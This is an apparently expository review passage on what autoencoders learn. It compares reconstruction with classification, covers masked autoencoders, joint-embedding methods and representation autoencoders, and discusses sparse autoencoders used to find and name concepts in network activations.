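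YᵀY + λXᵀX

The entry of YᵀY for two pictures is 1 if they belong to the same class and 0 otherwise. The entry of XᵀX is the sum of the products of their corresponding pixels, which measures how similar they look. The best code captures the K strongest patterns in the combined table, as far as linear functions of the pixels can express them.

As λ approaches zero, the solution depends only on class membership and becomes ordinary linear regression from pixels to labels, provided the code has at least as many entries as there are classes. As λ grows without limit, the solution depends only on pixel similarity and becomes PCA.

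In the two-feature example, with the mark itself as the target, a code that holds the brightness has a total loss of 1 + λ, which is 1 because the classifier can only guess, plus λ for the missing mark. A code that holds the mark has a loss of 9λ. The two losses are equal at λ = 1/8, and at any higher reconstruction weight the best code holds the brightness and loses the class. The switch at this point is abrupt. If the label depended on both features, the code would turn gradually from the regression solution towards PCA as λ increased.

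Classification and reconstruction agree completely only if the K strongest patterns in the two tables span the same space. Balestriero and LeCun never found this in practice, so they defined a graded measure of alignment:

alignment(k) = ‖YᵀY P₁…ₖ‖² / ‖YᵀY P‖²

The columns of P contain the values of the principal components across the training pictures, in order of variance and all scaled to the same length. P₁…ₖ contains only the first k columns. If the classes are equally common, alignment(k) is the share of the linearly predictable label information that remains after replacing each picture with its first k principal components. In the two-feature example, alignment(1) is 0 and alignment(2) is 1.

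Balestriero and LeCun computed the measure for seven image sets. When the pictures had no background, the two tasks were closely aligned even for codes 20% as long as the input. Alignment was lower for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, which has the same kind of small photographs but fewer classes. On Tiny ImageNet, which has more varied and detailed photographs in 200 classes, alignment rose linearly with code length, so a code a tenth as long as the input would keep only about a tenth of the linearly predictable label information.

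The straight line should be interpreted with some caution, because random labels would also produce one. No component would predict such labels better than any other. A linear classifier learns little about objects from the raw pixels of varied photographs, so the Tiny ImageNet result may partly reflect the classifier's weakness.

### Classifying filtered pictures

To go beyond linear classifiers, Balestriero and LeCun trained small deep networks on images with part of their content removed. They computed the principal directions of the Tiny ImageNet pixels and made two versions of the data set. One kept the highest-variance directions, up to 90% of the total variance, and the other kept the lowest-variance directions, which together held 20%. They then trained the same type of network from scratch to classify the images in each version.

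The network reached 45% accuracy on the high-variance version and 55% on the low-variance version. The filtered ImageNet photographs help to explain the difference, because the high-variance part consists mainly of blurry areas of light and colour, while the low-variance part keeps finer detail that makes the object easier to recognise. The low-variance part also gave higher accuracy on other sets of photographs, but not on pictures without backgrounds.

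The word "uninformative" in the paper's title is too strong for these results. Guessing among 200 classes would give 0.5% accuracy, so 45% means the high-variance directions contain a lot of information about the class. The two versions also overlap, since their shares of the variance add up to 110%.

A bigger problem is that the two versions probably contain very different numbers of directions. Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) found in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* that five of CIFAR-10's 3,072 principal directions hold 90% of the variance. If Tiny ImageNet is similar, the test compared a few strong directions with thousands of weak ones. It does not show that a weak direction is more useful than a strong one.

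Ramesh and colleagues made a fairer comparison by dividing the directions of CIFAR-10 into bands of equal size and training a network on each. The strongest band gave the highest accuracy, and accuracy fell to 20% for the weakest, compared with 10% for guessing. The strongest directions also had the most mutual information with the class.

Nearly every other part of the pictures was useful for classification too. When Ramesh and colleagues kept only a band of fine detail in ImageNet photographs, the photographs became unrecognisable to people, but a network still classified more than 65% of them correctly. Randomly chosen bands with less than 20% of the signal's power also worked well. Information about the class therefore seems to be spread across the whole picture, with much of it repeated in several places.

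If a code has to consist of k principal directions, the k strongest are usually the best choice for classification as well as for reconstruction. But a code designed for classification can use weighted sums of directions instead. The best linear classifier for ten classes needs at most ten such sums, each of which can combine thousands of directions, strong and weak. Training on reconstruction does little to make the encoder form these sums, because each weak direction contributes so little to the error. Reconstruction therefore wastes capacity compared with a code made of such sums, even though the strong directions it records are useful.

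### What an autoencoder learns first

Balestriero and LeCun also proved that, if the encoder is flexible enough, a deep autoencoder starts training in the same way as the linear model, whatever its decoder. With a linear decoder, the match lasts throughout training. A deep autoencoder should therefore learn the directions of highest variance first.

They checked this in several designs, including convolutional and fully connected networks, by saving the reconstructions at different stages of training and measuring how much of each principal direction was present. In each case the high-variance directions appeared first, and the low-variance ones appeared exponentially more slowly.

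In a simple model with a single linear layer trained in small steps, the error along each direction shrinks at a rate proportional to the variance of that direction. In the two-feature example, the brightness error therefore shrinks nine times as fast as the mark error. When 1% of the brightness error is left, 60% of the mark error remains. If the variances differed by a factor of 1,000, 99.5% of the mark error would remain. In the data sets that Ramesh and colleagues examined, the largest and smallest variances often differed by a factor of more than a million.

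*Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics* (2021) describes a similar order of learning in images of jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions. The brightest pixels dominated the squared error. After 10 passes through the data, the autoencoder reproduced a smeared version of them, and after about 25 passes it reproduced them well. Further training kept refining the bright pixels rather than the dimmer ones, probably because learning the dimmer ones would have disrupted what the network had already learned.

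This order makes it hard to judge by eye when to stop training. The reconstructions may look good while the details that distinguish one class from another are still missing, and accuracy can keep rising long after the pictures stop visibly improving. In Burgess and colleagues' dSprites experiment, the order in which factors entered the code came instead from the limit on the code's capacity, so more training would not have helped.

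### Equal reconstruction, unequal accuracy

If the details that matter to a classifier hardly affect the reconstruction error, two autoencoders with the same error could have very different codes. Balestriero and LeCun looked for such pairs using Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. One autoencoder in each pair was trained only to reconstruct the images. The other had the same design and settings, but its training loss also included the classification loss of a linear classifier that took its code as input.

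The two kinds of autoencoder reached the same reconstruction error on the training and test pictures, but for a given error, classification accuracy ranged from about 50% to almost 90%. The result held for codes of various lengths, and the reconstructions looked equally good.

The two-feature example shows how this is possible. Suppose the variance of the mark is 0.01 instead of 1 and the code has room for both features. Leaving out the mark then raises the error by only 0.1% of the total variance, which differences between training runs could easily hide, but it lowers the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 50%.

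This goes further than the remixing argument for plain autoencoders, because rotating a code doesn't change how well a linear probe performs on it, whereas probe performance differed within these pairs.

A code may score lower on a linear probe because it lacks the information or because a linear model has trouble reading it. In a test by Pihlgren and colleagues on photographs of house numbers, a linear model identified 29% of the digits from the 128-entry code of a pixel-trained autoencoder, while a small neural network identified 82%. Balestriero and LeCun therefore also tested one pair of autoencoders with a nonlinear classifier, and the one trained with labels still scored far higher.

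The experiment shows that good codes for both tasks exist, but it used labels to find them, so it does not measure how much accuracy varies among autoencoders trained only on reconstruction. Ghandikota, in *The 'Ill-Posed' Reconstruction Gap of Masked Autoencoders*, ran a larger version with 586 masked autoencoders, which see part of a picture and must fill in the rest. At nearly equal reconstruction error, accuracy on Imagenette varied by 55 to 65 percentage points. But most of this spread came from training some models towards the labels and others away from them. Models with no such guidance scored around 10%, the accuracy of guessing, so this experiment cannot show how much accuracy varies without labels either.

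### When one code can serve both tasks

In the pairs of autoencoders, adding the classification loss did not make the reconstructions worse, because the code had enough room for the information both tasks need. BotCL's decoder worked from a code with far less room, at most 50 values that training pushed towards 0 or 1.

According to Balestriero and LeCun, the code has to grow with the resolution of the images and the complexity of their backgrounds, since both add high-variance directions, which reconstruction captures first. Reconstruction and classification conflict little on images without backgrounds, such as handwritten digits, because most of the pixel variation comes from the object itself. A code that rebuilds the object well therefore also contains the information a classifier needs.

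This may be another reason early work on disentanglement looked promising. In dSprites and 3D Shapes, almost everything that changes many pixels is something a person would name. In photographs, much of the variance comes from lighting and scenery, and an autoencoder may record these in detail before it records what kind of animal is in the picture.

Lighting and scenery are concepts too, however. A code that mostly describes the sky may be useful for learning how photographs differ, even if it is little help in sorting them by species. Similarly, a code for SmallNORB that records the lighting before the kind of toy is a poor start for sorting toys, but it captures the largest source of variation in the pictures. Classification accuracy measures how well a code serves one set of labels, so low accuracy does not by itself mean that the code has failed to find concepts.

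Making the code longer doesn't fully solve the problem either. In the moon lander tests, 256 entries recorded the craft's position hardly better than 32 did, and the students in Ross and colleagues' study found longer codes harder to read. An alternative is to change the training task. Balestriero and LeCun proved that, for linear networks, hiding parts of the input can bring reconstruction and classification closer together, while adding Gaussian noise cannot.

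## Changing what is hidden or what is rebuilt, 2021 to 2026

A plain autoencoder takes in a whole picture and is trained to reproduce it. Researchers can hide part of the input, so that the network has to infer what is missing, or train the network to rebuild something other than pixels. Joint-embedding methods skip the rebuilding and train an encoder to give similar codes to two altered versions of the same picture.

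### Masked autoencoders

He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, set out the design that most later work follows:

1. Cut a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
2. Remove 147 of them, or 75%, at random.
3. The encoder turns the remaining 49 patches into 49 vectors. It is a vision transformer, a network in which patches exchange information with one another.
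4. The decoder receives these vectors and a placeholder for each missing patch. All the placeholders are the same learned vector, plus a signal for the patch's position.
5. The decoder predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the squared error on the missing patches only.

After training, users discard the decoder and give the encoder complete pictures.

For a complete picture, the encoder in the main experiments produces a code of 196 vectors with 1,024 numbers each. That is about 201,000 numbers, more than the 150,528 in the picture itself, so an encoder that received the whole picture could simply copy it. Hiding patches acts as the bottleneck, because the encoder cannot copy a patch it has not received.

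The method has to hide many patches because neighbouring patches look alike. If only a few are missing, the decoder can fill them in by extending nearby colours and lines. With 75% missing, about a third of the gaps (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32) have no visible patch directly above, below or beside them. To fill such a gap well, the network has to infer what is probably there from the rest of the picture. *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder* (2025) describes this as estimating the information that all the patches share and deriving the hidden patches from it.

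Kaiming He and colleagues tested the codes with linear probes on ImageNet. Accuracy rose steadily from 54.6% to 73.5% as they increased the hidden share of each image to 75%. BERT, a language model trained in a similar way, hides only about 15% of its input, because words carry more information than image patches and are harder to guess from their neighbours.

The pattern of hidden patches also affects probe accuracy. When He and colleagues kept one patch in every four on a regular grid, the task became easier and the reconstructions sharper, but accuracy fell to 66.0%. Hiding 75% of the picture in large blocks made the task harder and the reconstructions blurrier, and accuracy fell to 63.9%. Sharpness was therefore a poor measure of the code's quality.

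### Why masking can help and Gaussian noise cannot

Balestriero and LeCun extended their linear model to autoencoders that receive an altered picture and have to return the original. The best code records the directions that reduce the reconstruction error most. If the alteration adds Gaussian noise of variance s to every pixel, recording a direction of variance v reduces the error by

v² / (v + s)

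This number increases with v for every value of s. The noise lowers all the scores but leaves their order unchanged, so the code records the same directions. A linear classifier trained on the code performs exactly as well as it would without the noise.

Masking can change which pixels the code records. Suppose a picture has five pixels and the code has one entry. One pixel varies on its own, with variance 9. The other four always share the same value, each with variance 2, for a total of 8. A plain linear autoencoder records the lone pixel because 9 is more than 8. With noise of variance 4, the scores are 81/13 ≈ 6.2 for the lone pixel and 64/12 ≈ 5.3 for the group, so the code still records the lone pixel.

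If each pixel is hidden (set to zero) half the time, the lone pixel's score falls to 4.5, because its value can't be recovered from the other pixels when it is hidden. The group's value is lost only when all four of its pixels are hidden at once, so its score falls only to 6.4, and the code now records the group. If the loss counted only hidden pixels, as He and colleagues' does, the lone pixel would score zero.

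Masking thus favours information that appears in several places, such as the kind of animal in a photograph, which can often be recognised from the ears, legs or fur. But if the class depended on the lone pixel, masking would make the code worse. Balestriero and LeCun found both effects in their calculations on real pictures. For CIFAR-100, masking brought reconstruction and classification closer together, especially with short codes. For handwritten Arabic digits, where the two tasks already agreed well, masking reduced that agreement unless the masks covered single pixels. The best patch size varied between image sets and is hard to choose without labels.

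The result about noise covers linear networks with noise that is equally strong in every direction. Noise that is stronger in some directions can change the order, which raises the question of which alterations suit which data.

### Alterations that match what should be ignored

In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of training linear models on altered pictures: with labels, by reconstruction and by joint embedding. They assumed that each picture contains some useful features and some irrelevant ones.

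A joint-embedding method needs a safeguard, because an encoder that gave every picture the same code would make all pairs agree perfectly. In Van Assel and colleagues' version, the code entries must be uncorrelated and have a fixed size on average. The best code then records the features with the highest value of

v / (v + s)

Here v is the variance of a feature across pictures and s is the variance that the alterations add to it. The ratio v / (v + s) measures how stable a feature is under the alterations. Reconstruction uses the earlier score, v² / (v + s), which multiplies this stability by the feature's variance and so favours large features.

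In the earlier example, the pictures have a background brightness with variance 9 and a mark with variance 1 that determines the class. The code has one entry, and the amount of data is unlimited.

| Variance added to brightness | Variance added to the mark | Reconstruction scores (brightness, mark) | Joint-embedding scores (brightness, mark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6.23, 0.20 | 0.69, 0.20 |
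| 4 | 0 | 6.23, 1.00 | 0.69, 1.00 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.74, 1.00 | 0.08, 1.00 |

When the alterations affect both features equally, both methods record the brightness and lose the class. When they change only the brightness, joint embedding records the mark instead, however small the change, but reconstruction does so only if the added variance exceeds 72, eight times the natural variance of the brightness.

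Van Assel and colleagues proved that with unlimited data, a linear supervised model ignores irrelevant features whatever alterations are used. In a small data set, brightness may happen to be related to the class, but with enough examples the relation averages out and the classifier stops using it. The other two methods can keep irrelevant features even with unlimited data if the alterations do not match those features closely enough.

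When irrelevant features are strong, joint embedding needs the alterations to match them less closely than reconstruction does. The reverse is true when they are weak. If there is one useful feature, an irrelevant feature counts as strong when its variance is higher than the useful feature's. Suppose the brightness has a variance of only 0.25, and badly chosen alterations add a variance of 1 to the mark but 0.1 to the brightness. Reconstruction still records the mark (0.50 against 0.18 for the brightness), while joint embedding records the brightness (0.71 against 0.50 for the mark). Van Assel and colleagues therefore recommend reconstruction when irrelevant features are weak and little is known about suitable alterations, and joint embedding when good alterations are available or for most real data, where features such as backgrounds are strong.

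Earlier experiments with deep networks also suggest that joint embedding depends more on the choice of alterations than reconstruction does. He and colleagues cite a study in which two joint-embedding methods, BYOL and SimCLR, lost 13 and 28 points of accuracy when the only alteration was cropping. The masked autoencoder did best with cropping alone. Without cropping, its probe accuracy fell from 73.5% to 65.7%, but its accuracy after fine-tuning the whole encoder with labels fell by less than one point.

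### Training on corrupted photographs

Van Assel and colleagues tested the theory on deep networks by training three models on ImageNet photographs they had pixelated, blurred or covered with noise. Two of the models, BYOL and DINO, are joint-embedding methods. The table gives linear-probe accuracy at the mildest and most severe of five corruption levels, and the relative fall in accuracy averaged over the three types of corruption.

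| Method | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 66.7% → 58.7% | 67.2% → 56.4% | 70.1% → 63.8% | 12.4% |
| DINO | 68.7% → 60.2% | 67.6% → 59.0% | 69.4% → 64.9% | 10.5% |
| Masked autoencoder | 64.9% → 46.8% | 61.6% → 44.8% | 64.1% → 51.3% | 25.1% |

The masked autoencoder lost about twice as much accuracy as the others, as the theory predicts when irrelevant features are strong. DINO and the masked autoencoder used the same kind of encoder, so architecture does not explain the difference between them.

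However, linear probes may put masked autoencoders at a disadvantage. When He and colleagues fine-tuned just the last of their encoder's 24 blocks, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 81.0%. MoCo v3, a joint-embedding method, did better than the masked autoencoder with a linear probe but worse once they fine-tuned one or more blocks of each model. The masked autoencoder's code evidently contained class information that a linear probe could not extract. The corruption test does not show how much of the loss fine-tuning would recover.

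Van Assel and colleagues also tried matching the alterations to a known corruption. They trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 photographs covered with fog. At the second most severe fog level, accuracy was 49.0%. Adding more fog as one of the alterations raised it to 67.1%, because SimCLR then had to produce similar codes for the same photograph under different amounts of fog. Matching the alterations helped with most of the 16 corruptions, but not with brightness changes or spatter.

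This remedy requires someone to know that fog is irrelevant, just as Michlo and colleagues' blurred loss for XYSquares required knowing that position mattered.

### Pixio

*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a strong case for continuing to rebuild pixels. Its model, Pixio, is a masked autoencoder with four changes. To measure the effect on classification, the researchers gave each picture the most common class among the ten training pictures with the nearest codes.

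- **A deeper decoder.** It has 32 blocks instead of 8. In the original 32-block encoder, the most useful vectors came from around block 20, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the later blocks were doing part of the decoder's work. Deepening the decoder raised classification accuracy from 35.3% to 55.8%. Making it both deep and wide was worse, perhaps because the encoder then had too little to do.
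- **Larger hidden areas.** Pixio hides squares of 4 by 4 patches, which makes it harder to copy from a visible neighbour. Even squares of 2 by 2 raised accuracy by 19 points over single patches. Squares of 8 by 8 gave poor results because their content was too hard to predict.
- **More class tokens.** These are extra vectors that belong to no particular patch and can gather information about the whole picture. Pixio has eight instead of one. Going from one to four raised accuracy from 63.3% to 75.1%.
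- **More pictures.** Pixio learned from 2 billion pictures from the web instead of the 1.3 million in ImageNet. Yang and colleagues sampled pictures more often if an earlier model had found them hard to rebuild, and filtered out many that were mostly text.

The tests of the separate changes used different settings, so the gains do not add up.

The clearest success is in estimating depth, the distance from the camera to each point in a picture. Yang and colleagues compared Pixio with DINOv3, a leading joint-embedding model. They froze each encoder and trained a small network, or a single linear layer, to predict depth from its code. The table gives the errors on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes.

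| Encoder | Parameters | Error with a small network | Error with a linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original masked autoencoder | 631 million | 0.465 | 0.595 |
| DINOv3 | 841 million | 0.320 | 0.559 |
| Pixio | 631 million | 0.268 | 0.366 |

With the linear layer, Pixio's depth error was about a third lower than DINOv3's, so depth was much easier to read from Pixio's code. Pixio also did better on a set of robot-control tasks (78.4 against 75.3) and about equally well at outlining objects and regions. However, this version of Pixio learned to imitate the codes of a larger Pixio model with 5.4 billion parameters, and only the larger model learned directly from pixels.

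Pixio was weaker at classification. This version classified 63.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly by nearest neighbours, and the largest version 68.4%. DINOv3 was ahead with a linear probe, but the gap narrowed substantially when Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the last encoder block. DINOv3 also had the advantage that about 10% of its training data came from ImageNet. In Yang and colleagues' tests, training a smaller Pixio on ImageNet alone instead of the web pictures raised its accuracy from 59.5% to 77.2%, but also raised its depth error from 0.321 to 0.395.

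Which features are irrelevant depends on the task. A chair's apparent size helps in estimating its distance but not in recognizing it as a chair. Joint-embedding training that compares a close crop with a wide one favors discarding apparent size, but a decoder needs it to draw the chair.

When Yang and colleagues extended Pixio's loss to the visible patches, results became substantially worse across their tasks, so Pixio's success does not show that plain autoencoding works.

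### New decoders for frozen encoders

In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether a code that is good for classification has lost the detail needed to rebuild the picture. They froze encoders that were already trained, trained a new decoder for each, and called the result a representation autoencoder. They wanted to improve image generators that first produce a code and then decode it. These generators usually rely on the code of a VAE.

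The table compares the standard VAE for this purpose with three representation autoencoders. SigLIP2 was trained on pictures paired with text, and DINOv2 is the predecessor of DINOv3. The reconstruction score, rFID, uses features from an image classifier to measure how much the overall statistics of the rebuilt pictures differ from those of the originals, so lower is better.

| Encoder | Reconstruction score | Linear-probe accuracy |
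|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE | 0.62 | 8.0% |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.53 | 79.1% |
| DINOv2 | 0.49 | 84.5% |

All four rebuilt pictures well by this measure, but a linear probe could predict the class much better from some of their codes than from others. DINOv2 was not trained to rebuild pixels, yet a decoder could still produce convincing pictures from its code.

The VAE's low accuracy may come from its shorter code as well as its different training task. Its code for a picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 4,096 numbers, while each of the other codes has 196,608, as many as the picture itself. The masked autoencoder and DINOv2 make a better comparison because their codes are the same length. The masked autoencoder has the better reconstruction score, but its probe accuracy is 16.5 points lower. This gap must come from what information training put into the codes and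 how it arranged that information. DINOv2 was also trained on a larger and more varied collection of pictures, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

A good rFID means that the rebuilt pictures look realistic as a group, but a decoder can achieve this by inventing plausible detail. Zheng and colleagues' training encouraged realism, since part of the loss came from a second network trained to distinguish rebuilt pictures from originals. *DC-SAE* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares each picture with its own reconstruction pixel by pixel. A representation autoencoder had a better rFID than the standard VAE but scored 19.20 decibels to the VAE's 24.08 (higher is better), which means its squared error was about three times as large.

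Much of the missing detail turned out to be in the encoder's earlier layers. In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added up the outputs of the last 23 layers of a frozen DINOv3 encoder instead of using only the final one. The code stayed the same length, but the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 18.93 decibels with the usual method to 27.03, which cut the squared error to less than a sixth. Linear-probe accuracy hardly changed (85.24% against 85.39%). A single code can therefore support both accurate reconstruction and accurate classification if it is long enough.

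The conflict returns when the code is smaller. Huang and colleagues halved the width and height of the picture before giving it to a frozen encoder, so the code had a quarter as many vectors and the signal-to-noise ratio fell to about 15 decibels. They recovered the detail by adding a second encoder, which learned to supply the textures, colours and edges that the first had left out.

These results distinguish two difficulties. In a short code, pixel detail leaves less room for information about the class. A long code can hold both, but a pixel loss still does little to make the encoder arrange the information so that a simple classifier can predict the class. Masking, joint embedding and training with text all encourage such an arrangement, to different degrees.

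### Useful codes and readable codes

A code is useful if another model can easily learn a task from it, even if a person can't tell what any of its entries represents. The experiments with masking, joint embedding and frozen encoders measured usefulness, often with linear probes, which perform equally well when the code is rotated.

In Van Assel and colleagues' linear models, as in a plain linear autoencoder, any invertible remix of the code allows equally good reconstruction. Joint embedding requires the code's entries to be uncorrelated and of fixed size, so the code cannot be stretched or skewed, but any rotation of it is still an equally good solution. Matching the alterations to the irrelevant features determines which information the code keeps, but not which entry holds it.

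Yang and colleagues hoped that each class token in Pixio's code would capture something different, such as the objects, layout, lighting or style, so they added a penalty that pushed the tokens apart. The model became slightly better at outlining objects and estimating depth, but it became much worse at ImageNet classification and its training became unstable, so they dropped the penalty.

### Rebuilding features to find objects

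A code can also gain some structure from its architecture. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (Seitzer, Horn and colleagues, 2022) introduced DINOSAUR, which is designed to give each object in a photograph its own part of the code. A frozen DINO encoder first turns the picture into one feature vector per patch. A small set of vectors called slots then compete for the patches, and each slot summarises the patches it wins. A decoder rebuilds the feature vectors, rather than the pixels, from the slots alone.

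Earlier slot models rebuilt pixels and worked mainly on synthetic scenes. In a photograph, a person's dark hair and bright shirt differ in colour, so putting both in one slot gives a pixel decoder little advantage over grouping areas of similar colour. DINOSAUR instead rebuilt DINO features, which tend to be more alike across parts of the same object, so grouping by object makes them easier to rebuild. It found objects in everyday photographs without object labels, although someone still had to choose the number of slots.

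Slots are easier to read than the codes of the other models here because people can see which region of the picture each slot covers. But the numbers inside a slot are still unnamed, and the remixing argument applies to them too.

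## Rebuilding a network's activations with sparse or worded codes, 2023 to 2026

DINOSAUR's decoder rebuilt the features of a trained network instead of pixels, which helped it separate objects in photographs. Since 2023, many researchers have also rebuilt a network's features to look for concepts. They run a trained network on an input, record its activation (the vector of numbers at one layer), and train an autoencoder to rebuild that vector. A language model has one activation per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word).

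Squared error on pixels gives little weight to a small ball in a large room. A network that has learned to recognise balls may respond strongly to it, so the ball can account for much of the difference between two activations. The trained network has already done much of the organising that a plain autoencoder has little reason to do. However, a code for the network's activations will miss any property that the network ignores.

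Good reconstruction also guarantees something about the network's output. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove that

output error ≤ L × reconstruction error

where L is the most that the output can change for each unit of change in the activation. If L is 3 and the typical error in the rebuilt activation is 0.2, feeding it back into the network changes the output by at most 0.6 on the same kind of average. But this bound applies to the code as a whole. It holds just as well after someone remixes the entries, so it says nothing about whether a person can read them.

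### Why a long, sparse code can have preferred axes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a very long code in which only a few entries are active at once. For an activation h, it computes

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

where z is the code, ĥ is the rebuilt activation, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (sum of the entries of z)

The second term penalizes activity, and α sets how strongly. Some versions, called TopK, drop this term and keep only the k largest entries. Each entry has its own direction, a column of W₂, which the decoder adds to the rebuilt activation in proportion to the entry's value. The directions all have length 1, because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by shrinking the entries and lengthening the directions.

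Rotating the entries of a short, dense code leaves the reconstruction loss unchanged. Sparsity removes this freedom if the underlying features are sparse. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and each input contains either feature A, which gives (1, 0), or feature B, which gives (0, 1). A code with one entry per feature has a total activity of 1 for every input. After a rotation by 45 degrees, feature A has the code (0.71, 0.71), so its total activity rises to 1.41. Feature B has the code (−0.71, 0.71), but ReLU sets the negative entry to zero, so the rebuilt activation is (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. The clean code therefore has a lower loss, even without the noise that picks out axes in a VAE.

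The length of the code matters because a network may represent more features than its activation has numbers. For example, three features can lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. A code with two entries can record any point in the plane, but it needs a third to give each feature its own entry.

However, these axes need not be concepts. If A and B often occur together, the activation is often (1, 1). Two separate entries need a total activity of 2 to rebuild it, but a third entry that points along the diagonal needs only 1.41. An SAE with spare entries may therefore use one for the combination and leave the two simpler ones inactive. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) mentions a similar case in language models, where an entry for the word "lion" can keep a more general entry for words beginning with L inactive.

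SAEs assume that every activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list. This added assumption is why they do not contradict the 2019 impossibility theorem. Where a network stores information in another way, the SAE's directions may have no particular meaning.

### Naming the entries and classifying with them

An SAE's entries come without names. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an easy way to name them for CLIP, a model that places pictures and texts in the same space. It then used the named entries to build a concept bottleneck without concept labels.

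1. They trained an SAE to rebuild CLIP's codes for a large, general collection of pictures.
2. They compared each entry's direction with CLIP's codes for 20,000 common English words, and named the entry after the word at the smallest angle.
3. For each classification task, they froze the SAE and trained a linear classifier on its entries, with a penalty that kept most of the classifier's weights near zero.

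The same entries are used for several tasks, including sorting objects and recognising places. For one photograph, the strongest concepts were "colourful", "spheres" and "fence", and the classifier labelled it "ball pit".

In a user study, people saw only the pictures that activated each entry most strongly, as in most of the earlier studies. They judged whether the pictures had something in common and whether the entry's name fitted. SAE entries did better than CLIP's own neurons on both questions. Entries whose directions were far from every word did poorly, so some of them probably matched no concept a person would recognise.

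An entry's name is only the nearest word in the vocabulary. Mahajan (2026), in *Discover-then-name*, describes two entries that were both named "bridges". Adding "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary distinguished them. Removing "bridge" instead produced the names "Prague" and "Lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges. In another case, "toaster" counted towards the class "junkyard", apparently because of a corroded surface.

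Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, choose the names more carefully. A language model that accepts pictures describes the ones that activate each SAE entry most strongly, and a language model then rejects concepts that are hard to see or irrelevant to the task. An algorithm picks a set of the remaining concepts whose CLIP codes can rebuild the pictures' codes. The method writes each picture's code as a weighted sum of a few of these word codes, discards the part the sum doesn't capture, and trains a linear classifier on the sum.

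This classifier averaged 86.97% accuracy across 11 image sets, against 87.38% for a linear probe on the original CLIP code. It was slightly better than the probe on ImageNet (84.48% against 83.90%) and worse on skin tumours (81.39% against 83.18%). BotCL lost much more accuracy when it had to rebuild photographs from its concepts. Rebuilding CLIP's code is easier to combine with classification because CLIP has already discarded much of the pixel detail.

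High accuracy doesn't prove that the names explain the answers. A set of words can rebuild every CLIP code exactly, whatever the words mean, if their vectors include as many linearly independent ones as the code has numbers. Restricting each picture to a few words makes this harder, but the weights are continuous and can still carry information that the words don't convey.

An SAE may also miss concepts a user wants. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 65,536 entries on CLIP's 1,024-number activations for ImageNet pictures. It covered 96.3% of a list of 1,197 simple visual concepts, but only 72.8% and 55.3% of two longer lists related to ImageNet.

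They also tested whether each entry did what its name implied. They gave a blank white picture to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and switched on one entry inside its image encoder. If the entry was called "dog", LLaVA's one-word description of the picture should have been something like "dog". Only about 19% of the entries were above average both on this test and on how well their activity matched a concept. Another 20% matched a concept well but had little effect on the answer. Because the cut-offs were averages, entries that fell below them were not necessarily useless. Kulkarni and colleagues removed the weakest entries and added new ones trained to match a list of concepts supplied by the user. This raised both scores, but someone again had to choose the concepts in advance.

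Many entries may also never become active. In *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) attached an SAE with 8,192 entries to a VAE and gradually reduced the number of active entries from 500 to 50. By the end, 34% of the entries were dead on dSprites and 63% on 3D Shapes, while the VAE's MIG score stayed fairly stable. dSprites has only five factors and 3D Shapes six, so the SAE may not have lost any concepts despite having thousands of dead entries.

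### What sparse codes leave out

An SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, and what it loses can worsen the network's predictions. In a test cited by the research group EleutherAI, Gao and colleagues (2024) replaced the activations at one layer of OpenAI's GPT-4 with those rebuilt by an SAE with 16 million entries. GPT-4's predictions became as bad as if it had been trained with 90% less computation.

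Describing the entries in words loses still more information. EleutherAI used a language model to write a short description of each entry in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B. A second language model then read a passage and used the descriptions to predict which entries were active. With the standard method, it found about 42% of the active entries and did better on those with high values. Its guesses of how active each entry was had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the true values.

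Mistakes about inactive entries were an even bigger obstacle. The code had 131,000 entries, and only about 50 were active at a time. A reader who correctly rejects 90% of the inactive entries still marks about 13,000 of them as active. EleutherAI estimates that a reader would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. Even at that rate, about 131 false entries would remain, more than twice the number of real ones. So a description can fit an entry's best examples well and still be far too vague to replace the entry.

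### Entries that change with the random seed

If the loss had a single best set of axes and training always found it, two SAEs trained on the same activations would learn the same entries. Paulo and Belrose tested this on Pythia 160M, a small language model, by training two SAEs with 32,768 entries each on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. An algorithm then paired the entries so that their directions matched as closely as possible overall.

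An entry counted as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder weights both matched it to the same entry in the other SAE, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. That is an angle of about 46 degrees or less, which is close for vectors with many dimensions, since two random ones are almost perpendicular. The two SAEs shared 42% of their entries. SAEs with 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

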